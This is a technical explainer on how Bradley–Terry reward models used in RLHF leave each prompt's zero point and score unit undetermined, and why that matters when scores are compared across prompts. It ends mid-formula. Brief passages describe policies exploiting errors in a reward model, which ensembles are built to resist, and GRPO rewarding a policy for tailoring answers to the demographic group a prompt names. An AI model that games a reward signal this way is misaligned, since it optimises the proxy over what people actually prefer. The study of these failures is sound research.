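# Comparing reward model scores across prompts

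## How a reward model learns from pairs and where its scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where its scores stand in for human judgments because people could not read every response that training produces. The policy is the language model that developers train with these scores.

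Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons show which response to a prompt is better, but not whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Several routine uses of the scores nevertheless involve comparing responses to different prompts.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, made the recipe widely known. Labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked outputs of the resulting models, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that its outputs scored higher.

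### From a language model to a single number

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its last hidden state, a long vector of numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. To build their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and trained the network to output a single scalar. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the result as

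r(x, y) = Wᵀ h(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, h(x, y) the last hidden state and W a vector of the same length. W is the "head", and it is tiny beside the network that feeds it. In the default implementation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the head acts on the hidden state at the last real token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and the whole response. A model of this kind is a discriminative reward model: it scores in one pass and writes no judgement. Prompt and response go in as one sequence and one number comes out, so nothing in the architecture separates a part of the score that belongs to the question from a part that belongs to the answer.

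A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the labeller preferred and a response y⁻ that the labeller rejected. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept each prompt's pairs together as one batch element. The labels were noisy, with training labellers agreeing with each other about 73 percent of the time.

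### The Bradley–Terry loss

The link between scores and preferences comes from a much older model of contests. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Every contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If r is the logarithm of the strength, that chance becomes

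P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In a reward model the contestants are responses, and training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over the pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. The difference inside the brackets is the score gap, and the loss treats it as the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response.

If two responses to a prompt score 3 and 2, the gap is 1, the odds that the first is preferred are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the implied preference is 73 percent. If they score 4 and 2, the gap is 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the implied preference is 88 percent. A gap of 0 means an even chance. The loss on the pair is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.13 at 2, and it is 1.31 if the model scores the rejected response one point higher. The gradient that widens the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.73 for that misordered pair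 and 0.12 for the pair with a gap of 2. It never reaches zero, so further training can keep widening gaps that already have the right sign. According to Lambert, most practitioners stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Scores of 5 and 4 produce the same loss as scores of −3 and −4. Training therefore does not determine the prompt offset, a constant shared by the scores of all responses to a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

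A Bradley–Terry model applies to things that people can compare directly, and Hong and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, each prompt has its own such model with its own scoring function. The reward model uses one set of weights for all of them. Sharing weights is useful because it lets the network score prompts that no labeller has seen. The shared weights are also the only link between scores on different prompts, because no pair in the data compares responses to different prompts.

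The loss also assumes that labellers' preferences form a consistent ranking, because scores on a single line always do. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Fang and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

### Ratings and generative judges

Some datasets grade each response instead of recording a choice between two. In HelpSteer, for example, annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model can learn from such data by regression, which minimises the squared difference between score and rating. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that adding 2 to every score on a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but changes the regression loss, which pulls the average score on each prompt towards the average rating there. Ratings therefore give scores a common reference point across prompts, which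 pairs do not, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way from one prompt to the next. Outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution to, say, a mathematics problem is correct, also learn from individually labelled responses.

Some methods are hybrids. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the sigmoid that was larger when the labeller's preference was stronger. This gives the model some information about how wide the gap between two scores should be, but none about where zero lies. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

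A generative judge, by contrast, is a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and writes a verdict or a grade. Its scores do not come from a Bradley–Terry loss, and they are coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two closed judges rate the helpfulness of each response ten times with a single digit, then averaged the ratings. Same-prompt pairs still tied 27 percent of the time for one judge and 36 percent for the other. Lambert notes that generative judges tend to trail discriminative models on reward-model benchmarks.

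### What developers do with a score

OpenAI used **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) for InstructGPT. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The update then makes the response's tokens more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. The expectation comes from a value function, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs from the reward model.

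**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) does not use a value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Both algorithms usually include a **KL penalty**, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself made before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as the trained policy gives its own responses higher probability than the copy does. A coefficient β sets how many points the score must rise to offset a given amount of drift.

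**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form but replaces each response's score with β times the log of the policy's probability for that response divided by the frozen copy's. DPO involves a reward model only if developers use one beforehand for preference labelling, which means deciding which of two responses is preferred.

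**Best-of-n** involves no training. A model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

**Expected calibration error** measures how closely the preference probabilities implied by a reward model's score gaps match how often labellers prefer those responses. To compute it, one sorts held-out pairs into bins by implied probability, takes the absolute difference between the average implied probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. A gap of 1 implies a probability of about 73 percent, so if labellers prefer the higher-scored response in only 60 percent of the pairs with gaps near 1, that bin is off by about 13 points.

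### Which uses compare across prompts

Suppose a reward model scores two birthday poems 4 and 3, and two proofs of an inequality −1 and −3. Best-of-2 picks the first poem and the first proof, and preference labelling marks the same two as preferred. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, even though the scores differ by 1 for the poems and 2 for the proofs.

If a developer pools the four responses and keeps the higher-scoring half as training data, both poems are kept and both proofs are discarded, even though one of the poems has a predicted 73 percent chance of losing to the other. Subtracting the batch average of 0.75 from each score has a similar effect, leaving both poems with positive values and both proofs with negative ones. If the developer instead keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.5, only the proofs remain.

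Adding 5 to both proof scores makes the same filter keep one poem and one proof, but it does not change the training loss. There is therefore no basis in the pairs for preferring either set of scores. The original scores would be right if the poems are better as poems than the proofs are as proofs, but the loss does not measure that.

The table extends the example to the common uses of reward model scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a similar list for shifts, and the column on units follows from the arithmetic. A prompt's unit is how much preference, or quality, a one-point score gap represents on that prompt.

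| Use of the score | Effect of a shared shift on one prompt | Effect of a different unit on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | none | none |
| Marking the better of two responses | none | none |
| GRPO advantage | cancels | cancels |
| Keeping pairs above a global gap threshold | cancels | changes which pairs survive |
| Reward normalised over a mixed batch | changes the advantages | changes the advantages |
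| Keeping the top fraction of a pool, or all scores above a global threshold | changes the kept set | changes the kept set |
| Comparing average scores on identical prompts | cancels | changes how much each prompt counts |
| Comparing average scores on different prompts | changes the comparison | changes the comparison |

Comparing average scores can mislead when the averages come from different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues chose among fine-tuned checkpoints by reward-model score on a fixed validation set, so any prompt offset cancelled. The offset need not cancel on a dashboard that tracks a deployed model's mean score over whatever users asked that week. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski simulated this problem with five policies of between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, giving each policy one of four slices of a prompt set and ranking the policies by mean score. Across twenty such assignments,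 the ranking always matched the one on the full set for the most robust reward model, but differed from it in twelve for the least robust.

Global thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. In the same paper, a threshold that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, and 46 to 60 percent on the successor dataset HelpSteer2, for five of six reward models. Some of that increase may be a real difference in quality, since the two datasets draw on different sources of responses, but a developer cannot tell from the scores how much.

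Anyone who compares scores across prompts needs to know where zero lies on each prompt and what one point means there. They also need to know how noisy the scores are, meaning how much a score would change if the prompt were worded differently or the reward model were trained again on the same data. This noise affects best-of-n as well.

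## Why the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt

Take any reward model r and any function C that assigns one number to each prompt, and define a second reward model

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + C(x) − r(x, y⁻) − C(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through this gap, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. They also imply the same preference probabilities and so have the same calibration error. The sign of the gap determines whether a pair is in the right order, so r and r′ also have the same within-prompt accuracy and rank any number of responses to one prompt identically. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the constant need not depend on the prompt alone. The proof also covers a constant that depends on something else all the responses to a prompt share, such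 as the model that wrote them.

Adding more same-prompt pairs does not help, and no benchmark made of such pairs can distinguish r from r′. A dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 constants undetermined. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of a sports league, where a chain of matches connects any two players, only one constant is undetermined. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes it in the usual way, by requiring all strengths to sum to zero. Prompts are like separate leagues whose players never meet, so each has its own constant.

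Suppose a reward model scores two responses to prompt A at 2.0 and 1.0, and two responses to prompt B at 0.5 and −1.5. The gaps are 1.0 and 2.0, which imply that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73 percent of the time on A and 88 percent on B. A developer who pools the four responses and keeps the two with the highest scores keeps both responses to A. Adding 3 to both B scores changes them to 3.5 and 1.5. The gap and the implied preference on B stay the same, but the developer now keeps the better response to each prompt.

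Adding any amount between 0.5 and 3.5 gives that selection, and adding more selects both responses to B. No addition selects the worse response to B without the better one. The offset therefore affects how many of each prompt's responses enter the pool, and their order within the prompt determines which ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the between-prompt share, the fraction of all score variation that lies between prompts, can take any value from 0 to just below 1, depending on the choice of C.

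### The same result from the gradient

Write Δ for the score gap on a pair. The derivatives of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the two scores are

∂loss / ∂r(x, y⁺) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

∂loss / ∂r(x, y⁻) = +(1 − σ(Δ))

The derivatives of the loss with respect to a prompt's two scores sum to zero. On prompt A they are −0.27 and +0.27, and on prompt B they are −0.12 and +0.12. Raising both scores by the same small amount changes the loss by that amount times this sum, so the loss does not change. If a prompt has more than two responses, each pair contributes two opposite terms, so the total is still zero.

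Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, use this property to compare DPO with related methods. They call a loss pairwise if it depends on the difference between two scores, and pointwise if it pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately. A simple pointwise loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) ) − log σ( −r(x, y⁻) )

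On prompt A, if the preferred response has the score of 2.0, the derivatives of this loss with respect to the two scores are −0.12 and +0.73. They sum to +0.61, so gradient descent lowers the average of the two scores. The derivatives sum to zero only when the scores are equal and opposite, such as 0.5 and −0.5, so this loss does fix a zero point.

Fixing the zero point did not improve the policies that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, four pairwise methods reached win rates of 19.0 to 21.5 percent on ArenaHard, a benchmark of instruction following, and four pointwise methods reached 13.5 to 17.3 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups were hard to tell apart. The researchers hypothesize that pointwise losses use some of a network's capacity to change the average score of each prompt, which leaves less for correcting pairs that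 are still in the wrong order. They leave open whether removing prompt-level bias helps. The experiments tested policies, not separate reward models, but they give a reason to expect that a fixed zero point may have a drawback.

### Where the offset comes from

The loss does not directly constrain the offset, but the offset still changes during training because training updates the shared weights rather than the scores themselves.

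The simplest case is a reward model in which only the head W is trainable, so that r(x, y) = Wᵀ h(x, y) with fixed hidden states h. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses in one pair. A gradient step of size η adds η(1 − σ(Δ))(h⁺ − h⁻) to W. Consider some other prompt, and let m be the average hidden state of its responses. The average score on that prompt changes by

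η (1 − σ(Δ)) (h⁺ − h⁻) · m

The average score rises on prompts whose hidden states point in the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses on other prompts. For example, if labellers tend to prefer answers with worked steps, and some direction in the hidden state represents worked steps, training raises the scores of those answers. It also raises the average score of any prompt that usually gets such answers. The higher average may reflect a real difference in quality, or only the subject, since even bad answers to mathematics questions tend to contain worked steps.

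Some features differ between prompts but never between two responses to the same prompt, such as language when every response is in the language of its prompt. If a direction in the hidden state represents only such a feature, h⁺ − h⁻ has no component along it, and plain gradient steps leave W's component along that direction at its starting value. That part of the offset therefore comes from initialisation, so two training runs with different starting values can end with different offsets. When developers train the whole network, the hidden states also change and the formula no longer holds exactly, but a training step on one prompt still changes the scores on others.

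The loss thus leaves the offset undetermined, but the offset is a fairly regular function of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2026 paper by Hasanaliyev and colleagues that predicts a prompt's mean reward from an embedding of the prompt. That mean combines the arbitrary offset with whatever the network has learned about the average quality of the responses. On some rating data, the quality component is large enough that subtracting prompt means makes pooled selection worse.

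### An identical response under two prompts

One way to observe the prompt's contribution is to keep the response fixed and change the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using 1,737 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). Under the paper's labelling rules, the answer should not depend on the difference in any of these pairs, as with a request for cooking instructions.

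Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations that never refer to people, then sampled 16 responses per prompt from it. They scored each response under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a widely available Bradley–Terry reward model. They analysed only responses that contained no demographic words to swap, so each response was identical under both prompts.

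| | Race: white minus black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Mean size of shift, ignoring sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| White or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean shift, responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean shift, responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The last two rows show that responses do not all shift by the same amount, so the two prompts differ in more than their offsets. Demir and colleagues split the shift into a constant preference for one prompt, c, and a bonus, b, that a response gets under the prompt the policy wrote it for. A response written for the white prompt gains both when it is scored under the white prompt instead of the black one, so c + b = 0.331. A response written for the black prompt gains the constant but loses the bonus, so c −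 b = 0.153. This gives a constant of about 0.24 and a bonus of about 0.09. For gender, the same arithmetic gives about 0.23 and 0.15. These are averages, and individual comparisons vary widely around them in both directions.

The constant has no effect on best-of-n or GRPO, but a global threshold in pooled selection would favour responses to prompts about white or male people. The preference pairs don't support a constant of 0.24 over one of zero.

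Unlike a prompt offset, the bonus changes the score gaps between responses. On average, the lead of a response written for the white prompt over one written for the black prompt is 0.18 points larger under the white prompt than under the black one. The corresponding figure for gender is 0.29. GRPO therefore rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the group that the prompt mentions. Before reinforcement learning, responses written for a group scored almost the same under that group's prompt as responses written for its counterpart with the demographic words swapped. After ordinary GRPO, the responses written for the group scored higher.

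The constant also interfered with a remedy that Demir and colleagues tried. They added a training term that penalises the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, with each set of responses scored under its own prompt. This term penalises a difference in offset as if it were a difference in treatment, even if the answers are equally good. A second version swaps the demographic words and scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, which removes the constant. Three language models acting as judges rated the answers from this version the most even-handed of those from the five training methods in the study.

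### Forcing each pair to sum to zero

The offset affects ensembles of reward models even when all the responses are to one prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models so that a response that exploited an error in one would not automatically get a high combined score. Taking the median or minimum of the five scores is a cautious way to combine them, but both operations compare scores from different models, and each model has its own C(x).

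An ensemble that picks the response with the highest minimum score can change its choice when a constant is added to one model's scores. Suppose model 1 scores responses P and Q at 1 and 0, and model 2 scores them at −2 and 1. The minimum is −2 for P and 0 for Q, so the ensemble picks Q, the response on which the models disagree less. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores leaves its training loss unchanged, but the minimum becomes 1 for P and 0 for Q, so the ensemble picks P. Model 2 no longer affects the choice because its scores are never the lowest.

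Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training of each model. Written as a loss to minimise, the result for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + η ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

where η is a small positive number. (The paper's own formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would reward large sums. The text describes the sum as pushed towards zero, so the sign must be a slip.)

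The derivative of the penalty with respect to either score is 2η( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) ), so the penalty pushes both scores by equal amounts in the same direction. The Bradley–Terry term pushes them by equal amounts in opposite directions, which gives no gradient on their midpoint. The penalty supplies that gradient. If the network could set the offset of each prompt freely, it would move the midpoint of each pair to zero and leave the gap unchanged. The scores on prompt A would become 0.5 and −0.5, and those on prompt B would become 1.0 and −1.0.

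An ensemble that takes the median or minimum of its members' scores needs the members to agree on where zero lies for a given prompt, though any shared choice will do. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as judgments of factuality, need no penalty to fix the zero point. An ensemble that averages its members' scores can also do without the penalty when it ranks responses to one prompt, because the members' offsets average to the same constant for every response. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, and the differences between methods were small.

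Comparing responses to different prompts is a harder test, and the penalty provides only a convention for it. It favours a midpoint of zero for each pair, even if both responses to prompt A are excellent and both responses to prompt B are poor. The better response to B could then score 1.0 while the better response to A scores 0.5. If every pair summed exactly to zero, a score would measure only how far a response beat or lost to its rival, regardless of how good the rival was. If the model also ordered every pair correctly, keeping the top half of the pool would select the preferred response from every pair and no rejected ones.

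In practice the penalty is less strict than this, because its coefficient is small and the network can't set each offset separately when its weights are shared across prompts. On new prompts, zero is roughly the midpoint the network would predict for responses like those in the training pairs, so a stronger policy can still score above zero on average.

When a prompt has more than two responses, the penalty narrows the gaps between scores as well as setting the zero point. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 sum to zero, but their pairs sum to 1, 0 and −1, so the penalty can fall further only if the scores move closer together. In general, for n responses whose scores sum to zero, the squared pair sums add up to n − 2 times the sum of the squared scores. This narrowing would occur with the four to nine ranked responses per prompt that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, though it would be slight if η is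 small.

How much information the convention discards depends on the data. In HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly differs from prompt to prompt, so setting each prompt's midpoint to zero would remove little of what the annotators recorded. In the original HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings is between prompts, and a penalty that fully achieved its aim would remove that variation from the scores.

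## Why equal score gaps can mean different things

Subtracting one score from another on the same prompt removes the prompt's offset but not the unit its scores are measured in. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes that unit, because doubling every score on a prompt doubles the gaps and changes the loss. A gap of 1 should therefore mean, on every prompt, that 73 percent of labellers prefer the higher-scored response. But the loss does not fix how much better a response has to be to be preferred that often, and this can differ between prompts.

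Suppose 90 percent of annotators pick the better of two answers to a factual question, but only 60 percent pick the better of two poems. A reward model that matches these rates exactly has gaps of

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The first gap is more than five times the second, yet the differences in quality may be equal, because annotators may find poems harder to judge.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumption that would rule this out. In their account every response has a fixed quality q. Each annotator perceives that quality with some personal bias and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the chance of picking the first response is

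σ( (q₁ − q₂) / s )

The fitted gap is therefore the quality difference divided by s. Sun and colleagues assume that s is the same for all prompts and responses, and they note that one can then absorb it into the quality values. If s varies by prompt, absorbing it gives each prompt its own unit of quality. In the example, s would have to be 5.4 times larger for the poems than for the factual answers. We can estimate only the ratio of quality difference to noise from preference labels, so collecting more labels on the same pairs cannot tell us whether a gap is small because the quality difference is small or because the noise is large.

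Disagreement can also reflect taste. If 60 percent of readers strongly prefer rhymed verse and 40 percent strongly prefer free verse, the gap is 0.41, the same as for two poems that readers can barely tell apart. Careless labelling also limits how large a gap can be. If annotators accidentally mark the wrong response in one pair out of ten, no response can win more than 90 percent of its comparisons, so the gap cannot exceed 2.20. With one accident in fifty, the limit is 3.89.

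### One label per pair

So far the reward model has matched the annotators' preference rates exactly. With ten labels on a pair, nine of them for the first response, the loss on that pair is

−9 log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)

and it is lowest at Δ = 2.20. But preference datasets usually hold one comparison per pair, as Sun and colleagues point out. The loss is then just −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the gap grows. A single label shows which way the gap should point but not where it should stop.

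Something other than the label has to stop it, and one candidate is the length of training. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on one gap that starts at zero, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. For small steps the gap satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t

This gives a gap of about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Every tenfold increase in training adds roughly 2.3 points to the gap, even though the data stay the same.

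Regularisation can also stop the gap from growing. With a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² added, the loss has a minimum at a gap of 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01, so the developer's choice of λ sets the size of the gap.

The third influence is the network's features. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, annotators preferred the more detailed answer 90 times and the shorter one 10 times. If the network represents all 100 pairs alike, it has to give them the same gap, and the loss is lowest when that gap is 2.20 in favour of the detailed answer. If it can distinguish the ten exceptions, it can lower the loss further by widening the gap without limit, in favour of the detailed answer for 90 pairs and the shorter one for the other 10. Gaps can therefore match preference rates even with one label per pair, but only where the network represents many pairs alike. The number of pairs it represents alike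 can differ between common and rare types of request.

Statisticians call data separable when a model can classify every training example correctly. For a reward model with fixed hidden states, this means some head W orders every pair correctly. Doubling that W doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite W is best. If the fixed hidden states have only a few thousand dimensions, there may be no W that orders 80,000 pairs correctly, but a network with billions of trainable weights has far more freedom to fit them all.

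Sun and colleagues contrast this setting with a chatbot arena, where people vote on answers from competing models. In the arena data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model played over 26,000 on average. A reward model's training set has about half as many comparisons as responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can still learn the preference probabilities from such sparse data, provided that those probabilities vary smoothly with an embedding of the prompt and response. Their bound on the error shrinks as the number of pairs n grows, roughly as

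n^( −(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d) )

where α and β measure how regular and smooth the true probabilities are and d is the dimension of the embedding. With α = 1, β = 2 and d = 1,000, ten times as much data reduces this factor by about 1 percent. The theorem shows that accurate gaps are possible in the limit, but it gives little reason to expect them from a dataset of ordinary size.

### When only the order matters

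Sun and colleagues also argue that accurate score gaps are often unnecessary. A developer who uses a reward model to find the best response needs only the right order, which any increasing function of the true reward preserves. They call this property order consistency. The Bradley–Terry loss has this property, as does their proposed alternative, which works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers. Their experiments, which included more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, support using the classifiers as a substitute.

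Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 9. The order is right, so best-of-3 picks the same response with either set of numbers. But the gap between the first two responses is 0.1 instead of 1, and the gap between the last two is 8.9 instead of 1. A filter that keeps pairs with a gap of at least 1.5 would keep one of the three pairs under the true rewards but two under the model's scores.

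GRPO falls in between. It divides by the standard deviation, which removes any unit that all of a prompt's scores share but can't undo uneven stretching. The middle response has an advantage of 0 under the true rewards and −0.70 under the model's scores.

Order consistency also allows a different increasing function on every prompt, so a model can rank responses perfectly within each prompt while the units and offsets of its scores vary without limit across prompts. The argument justifies using Bradley–Terry scores for best-of-n and for marking the better of two responses, but not for uses that depend on the size of a gap.

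### Growing distances between hidden states

If training length, regularisation and features set the size of the gaps, the next question is whether they do so unevenly. Hong and colleagues looked for the source of growing gaps inside the network. For a reward model with head W, the gap is

Δ = ‖W‖ · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ · cos ψ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the two responses and ψ is the angle between W and their difference. The usual initialisation gives W a length of about 1, and Hong and colleagues found that it stayed close to 1 after training. Wider gaps therefore have to come from hidden states that move apart or line up better with W.

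In two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen2.5 and one Llama-3.2, the average distance between paired hidden states rose with each training epoch. The distances also became more spread out, with a longer tail of pairs that were very far apart. Training thus increased the distance much more for some pairs than for others.

Hong and colleagues argue that this growing spread in the size of hidden states makes reward models generalise badly. They trained models on 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. On new prompts with responses from the same 17 models, a Bradley–Terry model's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.705 with ArmoRM's. When the responses came from four other language models, the correlation fell to 0.587. The range of hidden-state sizes also differed between the test sets.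 This shows that the scale depends on the kind of data, but they compared whole test sets, not individual prompts.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ · ( mean of all scores in the batch )²

The formula resembles the penalty Eisenstein and colleagues used for ensembles, but it is much looser because it pushes only the batch average towards zero, not the midpoint of each pair. Prompt offsets of +5 and −5 cancel in that average, so the penalty does not give prompts a common zero point.

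The penalty does not directly limit gaps either. A batch in which every preferred response scores 10 and every rejected response scores −10 has a mean of zero and incurs no penalty. *On the Robustness of Reward Models* explains the method with a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would shrink extreme scores. But the derivative of the stated penalty is proportional to the batch mean and is the same for every response. The paper's explanation therefore does not follow from its formula, and the reason for the measured effects remains unclear.

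Those effects were that hidden-state sizes varied less and that the set of pairs the model ordered correctly changed. Hong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose responses differ subtly. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
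| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The model with λ = 0 is a checkpoint that its developer, Skywork, had already released, so other differences in training could explain part of the difference between its results and the rest. This problem doesn't affect the trend across the other three rows. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it by about as much on the others.

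Hong and colleagues also tried a hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which stops widening the score gap Δ once it reaches m. It occasionally beat the Bradley–Terry loss on responses from unseen models. The developer explicitly chooses the target gap m, which is the same for pairs that split annotators as for pairs on which they all agree.

### Updates that depend on how different two responses are

Hidden-state distance also affects how fast a gap grows. For the head, the size of the Bradley–Terry gradient on one pair is exactly

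(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar upper bound for the rest of the network, under an assumption about how smoothly its hidden states change. The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The second measures how far apart the model places the two responses, which need not reflect how much better one of them is.

In one preference pair, the preferred response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies, so the texts have little in common. In another, the responses are nearly identical code, but the rejected one has a logical error that makes it useless. Annotators may be equally sure about both pairs, but the second pair updates the reward model much less because its two responses have similar hidden states.

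Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal score gaps, which holds the first factor constant, and found that gradients within each group still grew with distance. They then compared the four categories of RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients on average.

They measured updates, and did not measure the gaps that trained models end up with. A simple case shows how one could lead to the other. If only the head is trainable and no other pair moves it in the same direction, a gradient step changes W by an amount proportional to the distance d. That change in W then alters the gap by an amount proportional to d². The earlier equation becomes

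Δ + e^Δ = 1 + d²t

At t = 10, a pair with d = 1 has a score gap of 2.2, which implies a 90 percent preference. A pair with d = 2 has a gap of 3.6, which implies 97 percent, even though each pair has only one label.

The difference matters because each pair has only one label, so its gap has no best value, and the gap that grows faster is wider whenever training stops. If each pair had many labels and the network could fit the label rates, distance would affect only how quickly a gap reached its best value.

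Xie and colleagues propose a remedy, NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They trained models of 2 and 3 billion parameters on two sets of 80,000 pairs. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, NormBT raised accuracy over the ordinary loss by 3.3 to 7.6 points on the Reasoning category and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average. Accuracy fell in some other categories, including by 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety in one combination.

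These gains support the claim that small distances slow learning on subtle pairs, but they don't show that NormBT gives gaps a common unit. In the simple case above, the gap still grows in proportion to d even when the update is divided by d. At t = 10, the pair with d = 2 would have a gap of 2.9, compared with 2.2 for the other pair.

Xie and colleagues also tested Hong and colleagues' batch-wise penalty on a 2-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23 percent with the penalty and 72.25 percent without it. The overall figures on RM-Bench were also flat.

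### Gaps that barely change with the prompt

A reward model can also order its training pairs correctly while barely using the prompts. Each pair of responses usually appears only once, under one prompt, so the network can often lower the loss using the responses alone. For example, it might learn that the better-organised answer is usually preferred without learning when organisation matters.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether score gaps depend on the prompt, using QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took response pairs from two datasets used in its training, replaced each prompt with randomly chosen ones and scored the same two responses again. The new score gaps still centred on the original values.

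A random prompt makes both responses irrelevant. It is unclear what the gap between two irrelevant responses should be, but there is little reason for it to stay the same. A more realistic example is a choice between a formal letter and a casual note. If the prompt asks for a message to a judge, perhaps 95 percent of people prefer the letter, and the correct gap is 2.94. If it asks for a message to a close friend, perhaps 20 percent do, and the correct gap is −1.39. If the model gives the letter a lead of 1.5 under both prompts, the gap is about half the correct size on the first and has the wrong sign on the second.

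Mao and colleagues describe the problem by splitting the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

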